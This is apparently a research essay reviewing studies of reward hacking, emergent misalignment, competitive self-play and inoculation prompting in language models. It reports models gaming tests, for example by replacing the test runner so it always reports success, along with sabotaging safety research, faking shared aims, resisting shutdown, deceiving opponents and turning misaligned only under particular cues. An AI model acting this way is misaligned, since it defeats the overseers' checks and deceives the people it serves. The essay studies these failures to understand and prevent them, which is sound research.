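Reward hacking happens in ordinary training, unlike rewards for wrong medical advice, which no developer would give deliberately. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, such as by making a program exit before the tests can fail it. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues trained models on *School of Reward Hacks*, about a thousand short conversations in which an assistant games harmless tasks, for example by stuffing a poem with words the user has promised to count. GPT-4.1 learned to game new tasks, but it also talked about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. Other models were affected less, and training on the coding examples alone didn't have this wider effect. As in the earlier work, the models learned by imitating examples.

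MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then studied reward hacking under reinforcement learning, in coding tasks from the company's real training. The experiment had two versions, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Models learned about the possible hacks from the prompt in one version, and from earlier training on invented articles and blog posts in the other. Once the models had learned to hack, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

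Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated this with openly available models and got weaker results. The models learned to hack reliably but became misaligned only in some runs. The most misaligned were 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. In one run, one of these gave bad answers to only 2.5% of the questions from the insecure-code study but misbehaved in 65% of trials of the "Frame Colleague" test.

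*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a version of that test in which the model works as a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can invent a violation, which would seriously harm someone who stands in the way of its advancement. But the model also gains from the harm, so even a 65% rate of inventing violations doesn't show that it is hostile to rivals as such.

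Jose and Stastny got a clearer effect from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests, described two ways of cheating in the prompt, and rewarded it for passing the tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the prompt instead called the cheating acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting, the model cheated without becoming more misaligned in other ways.

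They also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to defend this view, even in debate, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than a model that hadn't read the documents. Another set of documents taught the model to associate reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After that model learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. It seems easier to add an association than to remove one. A model's statement that competition is harmless would therefore be poor evidence about how training on competitive games will affect it.

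### A model that cheats without turning bad

The clearest contrary result comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied coding tasks that the models could cheat on. They used only reinforcement learning and never told the models that the hacks existed.

Both models began to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and it found hacks the researchers hadn't expected, such as replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new tasks. In one, a model plays against a strong chess program and can tamper with the game instead of outplaying it. The trained models tampered more often than the originals.

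The researchers found almost no misalignment beyond the cheating. On the questions from the insecure-code study, misaligned answers stayed at around 1%, and scores on Anthropic's tests were close to zero. The one exception was a test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause misalignment by adding a prompt that called reward hacking evil and forbade it. The models cheated less for a while, then resumed cheating without mentioning the instruction, and still showed no wider change.

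| Reinforcement learning study | Models | How the models learned about the hacks | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Prompt or invented documents | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt or invented documents | In some runs |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, with or without invented documents | Clear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | By trial and error | Almost none |

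An earlier OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues found an intermediate result. A model trained to hack real coding tasks scored 0% for misalignment on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature also became more active. A model can therefore show no misalignment on standard questions even when training has changed its behavior in other harmful ways.

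### What might explain the difference

Kimi and GPT-OSS can develop emergent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned both to imitate insecure code, and both became broadly misaligned. Something about their reinforcement learning, or about how these models respond to it, must have made the difference.

One possible explanation is how the models learned about the hacks. A model may associate a trick with bad characters if a prompt or document calls it a hack, but learn only that it works if it finds the trick by trial and error. This fits the table, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so the pattern could have another cause. Invented documents can't be necessary, since prompts were enough for Llama. The prompt forbidding cheating should also have made cheating look worse, yet it had no effect. However, the models were already cheating habitually when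 the researchers added it.

The variety of tricks may also matter. A model that uses the same trick thousands of times might come to write as "a cheat", while one that needs a different trick for each task might learn only the tricks themselves. Yudelson and Ivanov are unsure about this, partly because Anthropic's tasks were probably at least as varied as theirs. They also accept that their training may have been too short or badly tuned.

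Readers of their work also suggested that some models may have a more consistent character across situations, so a change in one situation spreads to more of the others. Recent models may have been trained on text about coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise harmless, which would give them a much milder character to adopt. One reader added that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment through reward hacking had failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is.

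There is also a general reason to expect reinforcement learning to change character less than imitation does. Imitation can require a large change, because the model learns to produce answers written by someone else, which may be very unlike its own. In reinforcement learning, the model writes every response itself, and training only makes some of them more common. If a helpful model never threatens anyone, training has no threats to reward. But if it makes even one threat that succeeds, training can make further threats more likely.

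### Good behaviour can spread too

If training on bad behaviour strengthens a bad character, training on good behaviour should strengthen a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded a model for showing those traits. These conversations made up 5% of the training. They gave a comparison model only ordinary training, using the same amount of computing power.

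The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on 3. In a stricter version of the experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests. On a test with impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%, although none of the added conversations involved code.

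The reward seems to have mattered more than what the conversations were about. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they didn't get the same gains. When they later fine-tuned the trained model on bad medical advice, its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, while the score of a model from before the reinforcement learning fell by 0.46 after the same fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether the good traits or simply the large amount of reinforcement learning caused the smaller drop.

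This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can change character across many areas. It shows that rewarding a narrow set of behaviours can have wide effects, which supports the worry about self-play. But developers rarely train a model on games alone, and a small amount of training that rewards fairness might outweigh whatever the games teach. The traits are also only loosely connected, so a change in one doesn't have to change all the others. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between alignment tests was about 0.1, where 1 would mean that the models always ranked in the same order.

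### What the account predicts for games

None of these experiments trained a model by self-play, so applying the persona account to games is an inference. The natural approach is to ask how much more likely each response would be from a hostile character than from a friendly one.

A winning move in tic-tac-toe is almost no evidence that a player is spiteful, because the best moves are the same for kind and spiteful players. If both are equally likely to make a move, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million such moves don't change the odds that the player is spiteful. Steady winning is evidence that the player doesn't hold back out of sympathy, but most kind people don't hold back in board games anyway.

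Insecure code also harms someone who asked for help, while an opponent in a game has agreed to compete. Marks and colleagues draw a similar distinction between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act. Making a legal move in a board game is more like acting in the play.

Negotiation games are different because there are many ways to do well in them. In Deal or No Deal, a player can lie about what a hat is worth to it, but the rules don't require it to. Suppose a generally dishonest character would tell such a lie twice as often as an honest one. Ten lies would then multiply the odds that the player has the dishonest character by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. A threat to wreck the deal unless the other side gives way could be even stronger evidence about character, especially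 if the player carries it out and ends up worse off. A lie should be weaker evidence of a dishonest character where the rules demand deception, as in Truth and Deception.

The reasoning a model writes during a game may affect its wider character more than the moves it makes. A sentence about wanting to humiliate the opponent suggests a hostile character even when the move that follows is ordinary. Unlike self-play, imitation training makes a model more likely to write such sentences even if they have no connection with winning. So if a stronger model writes about its opponents with contempt, the early stage in which some systems copy its games could do more harm than the competition itself.

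Macé and colleagues argue that spite can be a proxy for reward. Their argument applies to tic-tac-toe as much as to a negotiation scored as a contest, whereas the persona account predicts little change from tic-tac-toe and more from a negotiation that rewards lies and threats. If a model trained only on board games began to give up its own points to hurt others, that would be hard to explain with the persona account.

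## What happened to models trained to outdo or exploit others

### A model trained to exploit a cooperator

The experiment closest to such a test used the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of a board game. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model earn as many points as possible against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it three tests that weren't part of its training: the dictator game, a social value orientation test, and the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training.

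This is direct evidence that a narrow reward for exploiting someone can change how a model treats others elsewhere, but it isn't yet evidence of hostility. Jiao and colleagues mention selfishness and individualism in summarising their results, but not rivalry. The dictator game can't detect spite, and the orientation test would have labelled a strongly spiteful model "competitive" rather than individualistic. The questionnaire covers both a wish to be admired and rivalry with others, so a higher total could come from the wish to be admired alone.

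From the reward alone, we would expect training to make a model more selfish but not spiteful. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Let $w$ again be the weight a player puts on its partner's points. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3 + 3w$ and defecting is worth 4, so the player defects if $w$ is below 1/3. A fairly kind player with $w = 0.5$ could play perfect chess, but it couldn't learn to exploit a cooperator unless it cared less about others or made an exception for this game. Neither chess nor this game rewards pushing $w$ below zero, because a selfish player with $w = 0$ already earns the maximum.

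Repeatedly exploiting a partner who keeps cooperating also betrays trust, which winning at chess does not. On the persona account, this makes it much stronger evidence of a callous character than a good chess move. Tennant and colleagues built the same distinction into one of their training rewards, which penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, but not for defecting against a defector. Another rewarded the model for the two players' combined points. Some strategies learned from these moral rewards carried over to other simple games, and moral rewards could also undo a selfish strategy a model had learned earlier.

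A less worrying explanation of what Jiao and colleagues found is that the model may simply have learned to pick whichever option gives it the most points. The dictator game and the orientation test both involve choosing between payoffs, as the training game does. Yudelson and Ivanov similarly describe their reward-hacking models as seeking success or reward where it was easy to get, with little else about them changed. A shift on the questionnaire, which offers no payoffs, would be harder to explain this way, but its answers are only self-reports.

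Comparing a model with its earlier self also can't show that the exploitation caused the change. A useful control would be a second copy trained on the same game against tit-for-tat, a player that cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 30 points over ten rounds, while always defecting earns 13. A model rewarded for its total score would therefore learn to cooperate for most of the game. If this copy also became more selfish on the tests, the likely cause would be training for points in general rather than exploitation.

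### Greedy play between copies

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually leads to greedy play, even against a copy that learns at the same time and can retaliate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play on three games where both players do better if they cooperate. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves relabelled A and B. In the other two, players bid for shares of some items. All the models, including those that had cooperated at first, ended up playing greedily in all three games.

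In the bidding game Trust-and-Split, two greedy players score less than two who cooperate. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only its own hand, so they exchange one message each to find out who values the coins more. Then both bid for ten coins, and if the bids add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to their bids. Two greedy players each bid ten and get five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the low-value player bid nothing, the other would get 100. Over many rounds both would average 50, since each has the better hand about half the time.

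The models trained by ordinary self-play averaged exactly 27.5, and models rewarded for the two players' combined score averaged 49.9. A low-value player who bids for everything gains 5 points, and the other player loses 50. Within a single round, any player with $w$ below 0.1 would bid this way, including a purely selfish one, so the behavior doesn't by itself show spite.

We would expect this result from the update rule in a general-sum game, but self-play doesn't always end this way. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues study much simpler programs that learn an estimated value for each move. They prove that under broad conditions these programs learn to cooperate by a rule called Pavlov, which repeats a move that went well and switches after one that went badly. They use "collude" in the title because the same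 behaviour is harmful when the players are companies that learn to keep prices high.

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy language models told each other their hands truthfully and then both bid for all the coins. Lying would probably have gained them nothing, because a greedy copy bids for everything whatever it is told. Liao and colleagues similarly note that fully rational players have no use for communication in two-player zero-sum games.

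Lying appeared when the opponent was trusting and didn't learn. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to pull ahead. It sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have meant that it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS lowered its bid. A single run against GPT-5 Nano produced similar exploitation. In this game, playing against its own copy made the model greedy but gave it less reason to deceive, because a copy that learns, unlike a frozen opponent, can stop falling for the trick.

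### Training that takes the opponent into account

Piche and colleagues then tried a method called Advantage Alignment, which also counts what a move does for the other player. Ordinary training credits a move in round $t$ with $A^1_t$, the amount by which it turned out better for the model than expected. If $A^2_t$ is the same quantity for the other player, the new method credits the move with

$$A^1_t + w_t A^2_t, \qquad w_t = \beta\gamma \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

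where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term and $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more influence. In this form, it is the familiar formula $x + wy$ with a weight that changes during the game. If the model has recently done better than expected, $w_t$ is positive and training rewards it for helping the other player. If it has done worse, $w_t$ is negative and training rewards it for hurting the other player. The trained models play much like tit-for-tat.

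| Average points per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Item bidding without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Two copies trained with Advantage Alignment | 2.96 | 109.8 | 41.6 |

These models were also fairly hard for greedy players to exploit. In Trust-and-Split they averaged 26.2 points to the greedy player's 30.0, while models rewarded for the combined score were badly exploited, averaging 17.5 points to 50.6. When the researchers froze one of the new models and trained another against it by ordinary reinforcement learning, the second model learned to cooperate. Training against GPT-OSS with the same selfish reward had produced lying, so what a model learns from that reward depends heavily on how easily it can exploit its opponent.

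The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and an Olmo 3 model trained with the same settings began to produce garbled text. Even the successful models took some advantage of players who always cooperated.

To make cooperation robust, the negative weight rewards a model for reducing another player's payoff after a run of bad results. This is retaliation, which is closer to vengefulness than to hostility toward rivals as such. Piche and colleagues tested their models only on the games themselves, so their results don't show whether a habit of punishing others would appear in other tasks. The method also can't encourage cooperation in a zero-sum game, because there the added term only rescales the credit for the model's own result.

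Knowing how an opponent learns can also help a model exploit it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two separate copies of a small Gemma model against each other. One was an ordinary learner that updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The other, the "shaper", updated only after 100 rounds, so its score included the effect of its play on the first model's learning. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, but in a control experiment this information alone wasn't enough to exploit the learner.

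| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's opponent scored less than the 1 point a round it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the shaper won almost every round. A model in ordinary self-play can't exploit an opponent this way, because there is no separate learner to steer.

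In the stag hunt, the same method led both players to their best outcome. Whether shaping helped or harmed the opponent depended on the payoffs. But Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each game, so they didn't find out how a model that had learned to exploit one partner would treat the next. A simple way to check would be to have the shaper trained on the prisoner's dilemma play the stag hunt.

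### Competing for an audience

Competition can also harm people who aren't competing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or post. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different backgrounds, who commented on both versions and chose the one they preferred. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

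El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the losing version. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict what each of the twenty people had written about the two versions. The idea was that comments can show which parts of a pitch worked, not just which pitch won.

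GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for five problems: misrepresentation in sales, populism and disinformation in elections, and disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. Across the two models, the problem became more common in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of posts after text feedback, even though the audience liked the posts better.

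Their best-known result is a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the model. The 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning, after which customers chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's about 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% in that version. Training with text feedback gained 5.9 points and produced the 14.0% rise, a relative increase from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and two of the checks flagged 2.54% both before and after the text-feedback training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining check.

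Other results are much firmer. After text feedback, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and every check gave nearly the same figures. The audience preferred its posts 57.5% of the time. The gains in persuasiveness extended from simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Competition or approval?

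El and Zou attribute the misbehaviour to competition, but their design suggests that the audience's approval is a more likely cause. The same model wrote both competing drafts and never saw one while writing the other, so it had no rival to study or become hostile toward. The contest only picked the better of the two drafts. If the twenty people had rated each draft separately and the researchers had kept the one with the higher rating, the training would have been almost the same. Developers use a similar procedure when they train models on people's preferences between two answers, and they usually don't call it competition.

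A second version of the experiment supports this reading, because changing the audience should have mattered less if competition itself were the cause. El and Zou replaced the audience's personal backgrounds with profiles that gave only demographics, such as age, education and income. The contest was the same, and the models won by similar or larger margins. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation didn't rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%.

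After rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, although customers preferred its pitches only 50.1% of the time. Some of the increase may therefore not depend on winning. A control trained on drafts chosen at random would show how much of the change comes from imitation alone.

Competition may still matter a great deal in real markets, where an honest company can lose customers to one that misleads them. This is the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about. An experiment would need at least two sellers that each keep training in response to the other to reproduce it.

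Customers, voters and readers bear most of the harm in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about hostility to rivals. The closest evidence comes from the campaign statements. In one example, the original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions wrote of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. But the model was speaking for a candidate, to voters who rewarded such language. El and Zou also use "emergent misalignment" more loosely than the insecure-code researchers do. They tested the models only on the kinds of writing the models were trained to do, so they didn't show that the dishonesty spread to other tasks.

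### How much carries over to zero-sum self-play

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where some players secretly belong to a hostile team and have to mislead the rest. Rewarding only wins against fixed opponents gave unstable results. In Werewolf, the average win rate reached about 88% during training and then fell to 38%. Rewarding correct guesses about who was on which team worked better, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. The researchers measured how well models read and influenced other players, but not whether the models wished those players harm.

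The table compares these experiments with two studies of zero-sum self-play from earlier sections.

| Study | Opponent | Zero-sum? | Does the opponent learn? | Who is harmed | Tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | A cooperative player | No | No | The cooperator | Three tests of social preference |
| Tennant and colleagues | Tit-for-tat or another model | No | In some versions | The partner, if the reward is selfish | Other simple games |
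| Piche and colleagues, self-play | Own copy | No | Yes | Both players | The same games |
| Piche and colleagues, fixed opponent | GPT-OSS-120B | No | No | GPT-OSS-120B | The same game |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | A separate copy | Only matching pennies | Yes | The opponent, except in cooperative games | The same games |
| El and Zou | Another draft by the same model | Only between the drafts | No | The audience | The same tasks with new material |
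| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | Fixed models | Between teams | No | The other team | Reading and influencing players |
| Liao and colleagues, competitive version | Own copy | Yes | Yes | The copy | The same game |
| Liu and colleagues | Own copy | Yes | Yes | The copy | Reasoning and new games |

Jiao and colleagues measured social preferences, which the studies of zero-sum self-play did not. But their game rewarded the model for betraying a partner who kept cooperating, so their result is a poor guide to how self-play on chess or poker would affect a model.

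Jiao and colleagues' training did, though, give the model about as good an opportunity to learn spite as a zero-sum game would. Against a cooperator, the model in effect chooses between (3, 3) and (4, 0), with its own points first. A player who wanted only to hurt its partner would choose (4, 0) every time and earn the highest possible score, just as such a player would in chess. Yet the change Jiao and colleagues describe was toward selfishness. This is evidence against the idea that models learn to value a rival's loss whenever doing so is rewarded, but only mild evidence, because the standard orientation test can label slight spite as individualism.

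Piche and colleagues' self-play results are more relevant to the argument from shared weights. Each model played an opponent with the same weights and still took coins that were worth ten times as much to the other player. Playing against a copy therefore doesn't prevent a model from becoming greedy. But the models became greedy in a game where players could gain by cooperating. Chess has no cooperative outcome, so it can't teach a model to abandon one.

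The results apply best to zero-sum training on negotiation, such as the trading games in GameSmith and the competitive version of Deal or No Deal, where a model can gain by misleading a partner who trusts it. Poker also rewards deception, but players expect bluffing, so a bluff doesn't betray anyone's trust. Any effect on how models treat others should be smaller after poker than after negotiation.

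## Whether calling it a game limits the spread of competitive behaviour

The prompts used in self-play give the rules, which player the model is and what counts as a win. Trying to win is therefore expected, as bluffing is in poker, and even a kind character would play hard. On the persona account, training should then leave the model's wider character mostly unchanged.

Researchers use this effect on purpose in inoculation prompting, where they tell the model during training that an otherwise bad behaviour is wanted in that setting. Experiments with this method are the best available guide to how much a game prompt limits the spread of competitive behaviour.

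### How inoculation prompting works

Suppose a developer has useful training examples that also show a habit the model shouldn't pick up. The developer adds an instruction asking for that habit to the start of every example, trains the model on the unchanged answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems that had been rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both when answering other questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

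Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Suppose a model chooses between two responses and gives the one in the training data probability $p$. Training it to imitate the data pushes up the log-odds of that response with strength $1-p$. If the model would use Spanish 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that to 90%, the push falls to 0.1.

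Reinforcement learning works differently, because a model has to try a behaviour before training can reward it. If the behaviour has probability $p$, the average update to its log-odds is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward between the two responses. An instruction that raises $p$ from 1% to 50% therefore makes the first updates about 25 times stronger, which is why Jose and Stastny warn that inoculation can speed up reward hacking. The instruction still makes the total change smaller, since the log-odds must rise by only 4.6 to get from 50% to 99%, compared with 9.2 from 1%.

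The instruction's effect also depends on what the model already associates with it. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then used "You are Bob" as the instruction. It worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A similar instruction about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well. A game prompt presumably works through associations too, and most writing about games treats trying to win as normal.

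### What the experiments found

Tan and colleagues also tested inoculation on emergent misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training prevented nearly all the broad misalignment in each case. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, even without the instruction.

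The instruction had to describe the behaviour to work. With insecure code, mentioning that the code often contains subtle errors worked, but a similar instruction with wording that covered only how often users ask for code did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They reduced four bad habits: writing code that passes only the visible test, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong arithmetic, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. Instructions that made the untrained model show more of the bad habit generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 where the researchers could measure them. But small changes in wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".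 In two of the settings, early results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

Both of these papers used imitation learning. Under reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation to reduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Inoculation also worked for Jose and Stastny, as described earlier, but they note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. Golechha and colleagues' models had become misaligned only in some runs, so there may have been less misalignment to prevent.

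*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured the cheating itself and found that two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training instruction present and almost never without it.

Anthropic now uses inoculation prompting in training its released models. Its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using the method in the "highest-risk settings", and its later report on Claude Mythos Preview calls it a backup against misaligned generalisation. The second report also says that, in a test, Anthropic's system for spotting reward hacks during training missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permitted.

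### Does an ordinary game prompt do the same job?

A prompt that describes tic-tac-toe explains the model's winning moves, but not everything else that training might reinforce along with them, such as contempt for the opponent in the model's reasoning. Negotiation games can leave more behaviour unexplained. If the prompt states only that the players may trade, it doesn't explain why the model lied about the value of its wheat or turned down a trade that would have helped both sides. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt would better limit the spread of competitive behaviour if it stated explicitly that only relative gains count and that bluffing is allowed.

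Wichers and colleagues' finding also suggests that developers could test the game prompt on a helpful model before training. If the model still points out threats to its opponent, the prompt hasn't made hard play likely, and training will have to change something else to produce it. If the model already plays to win, training has less left to change.

It is harder to say how much the prompts protected the base models in Liu and colleagues' self-play experiments. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that inoculation prompts have only a weak effect on base models, which don't reliably follow instructions. But Wichers and colleagues got good results with one base model, although none of their instructions had made it cheat before training.

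### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues provide the most serious evidence against relying on prompts. They took models that three common methods seemed to have protected from misalignment and changed the test questions to resemble the training data. Many of the models became misaligned again. They call this conditional misalignment, which is misalignment that appears only when something in the prompt triggers it.

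In one experiment, researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to answer inside a Python template.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
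| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The educational control in the original insecure-code experiment seemed to show that a legitimate reason for the code prevents wider misalignment. The last row qualifies that result. In GPT-4.1, the control prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but a question framed as class material could still bring it out. GPT-4o was hardly affected, at 0.3%.

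Inoculation produced less predictable triggers. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the prompt was included, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Some also did so after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and after an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

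Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training has two effects, a general shift in character and a set of habits tied to particular contexts. The methods they tested reduce the general shift but can leave the habits in place. These habits can affect more than the trained task. A cue from a coding task brought out harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code.

### A model that turns hostile only in contests

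Developers usually combine self-play games with other training, much as Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. The results above suggest that a model trained this way could be considerate in every ordinary test and turn hostile only when a situation looks like a contest. The cues might be numbered players, alternating turns, a running score or the word "opponent". Some of these also occur in auctions, contract negotiations and projects where several companies' models compete for the same resources.

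Hard bargaining in such a situation wouldn't by itself show hostility, because it may really be a contest. An experimenter could offer the earlier choice between (5, 5) and (4, 0) in neutral words, and again with numbered players and turns, keeping the payoffs and scoring the same. If self-play made the model choose (4, 0) more often only in the second version, it would have learned a conditional form of spite. The experimenter could also try prompts that tell the model not to compete, since an instruction with the opposite meaning was enough to bring back the Hitler persona.

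There is good reason to expect games to have a weaker effect than insecure code. In self-play, the model learns from its own responses, and this kind of training reduced conditional misalignment in one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. When they later used the same prompt with other questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had learned from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. But learning from its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B in a similar test.

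Training on written reasoning also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's wrong answers alone, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned under the training prompt, compared with 3.1% when the training data included the other model's reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning works as a longer inoculation prompt, because in it the other model explains that the user wants a wrong answer. A self-play model might get the same protection from writing "the rules reward blocking this line", but might not if it writes about humiliating its opponent.

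They also suspect that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the behaviour with bad character. This again suggests that chess is less risky than negotiations that reward lying.

None of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments used reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to self-play. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues found something similar after reinforcement learning on tasks that models could cheat on. Further safety training on chat removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Competitive situations are more likely to arise when a model acts as an agent than in chat.

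Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes similar-looking behaviour. In one test with several participants, the model was told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. It was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants, although it seemed well behaved overall. The model may simply have been following a forceful instruction, so the result isn't evidence about self-play, but it shows why tests of a model's attitude to rivals should include competitive instructions.

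### Narrowing what sets off the behaviour

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to make inoculation more precise. They studied training data in which only 5% of the examples were free of the bad habit. They repeated these clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the habit. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. The habit appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six experiments, and broad misalignment was lower in all three experiments that used harmful advice.

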